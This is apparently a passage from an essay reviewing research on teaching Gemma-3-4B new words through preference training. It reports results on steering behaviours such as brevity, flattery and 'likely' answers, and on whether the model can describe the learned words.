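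In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly, with concepts they had picked beforehand. The chosen responses showed the concept, such as flattery or brevity, and the rejected ones were the model's default answers. The researchers trained seven words for Gemma-3-4B on 2,100 examples each and tested them on 100 new questions. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's default behaviour and the training examples. The weakest word, for long answers, closed 36%.

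Preferred and default responses can therefore teach a model a word that works on new prompts. This is a weaker kind of teachability than in the chess study, where AlphaZero's students underwent further training and then found moves they had mostly missed before. Gemma's other weights never changed, so it must already have been able to flatter or to write a single sentence, and the new words gave users a way to ask for these behaviours. The words' success also doesn't show that Gemma had a separate concept for each one, because training can search for any input vector that produces the right behaviour.

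With one word, the researchers came closer to passing a concept from one model to another. They sampled answers from Gemini, a stronger model, and kept those that were more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. They then taught Gemma a word for this property, along with words for "short" and "numerical". When asked for a likely answer, Gemma succeeded 67% of the time after learning the word, compared with 28% when given five examples in the prompt instead.

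Gemma's answers were likely 72% of the time when the prompt asked only for a short one, so much of the new word's meaning may be brevity. The researchers reply that adding "likely" to a request for a numerical answer didn't make the answers shorter, yet the share of likely answers rose from 10% to 24%. But the share of numerical answers fell from 97% to 77%, so some of the gain may have come from dropping the numbers.

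The experiments also test descriptions more strictly than Movva and colleagues do, by checking whether a description changes what the model writes rather than whether it can sort existing texts. The researchers asked Gemma questions about each new word, had another model summarise the replies as an instruction, and put that instruction in the prompt instead of the word. The instructions closed 83% of the gap on average.

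A description can still pass for the wrong reason. The instruction for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself did. It included writing random strings of characters, which produces wrong answers but isn't what the training examples had in common.

Single-word synonyms did worse, and the best closed 39% of the gap on average. Some make little sense to people. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a one-sentence answer. When asked for "a lack answer", Gemma cut its responses from an average of 43 sentences to 16. Gemini's median fell from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had trained it on the new word. The two models evidently share an association unfamiliar to English speakers. Neither paper tested whether people could learn such a meaning from examples, as the grandmasters tried to do.

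The papers also don't train a word on an existing set of human choices. This would be fairly easy to try with LMArena's votes, for instance, and the model could then describe what the word had come to mean. A single word would have to combine everything the voters rewarded, including lists, direct answers and compliance with explicit requests. Training a separate word for each group of similar prompts would probably be more informative.
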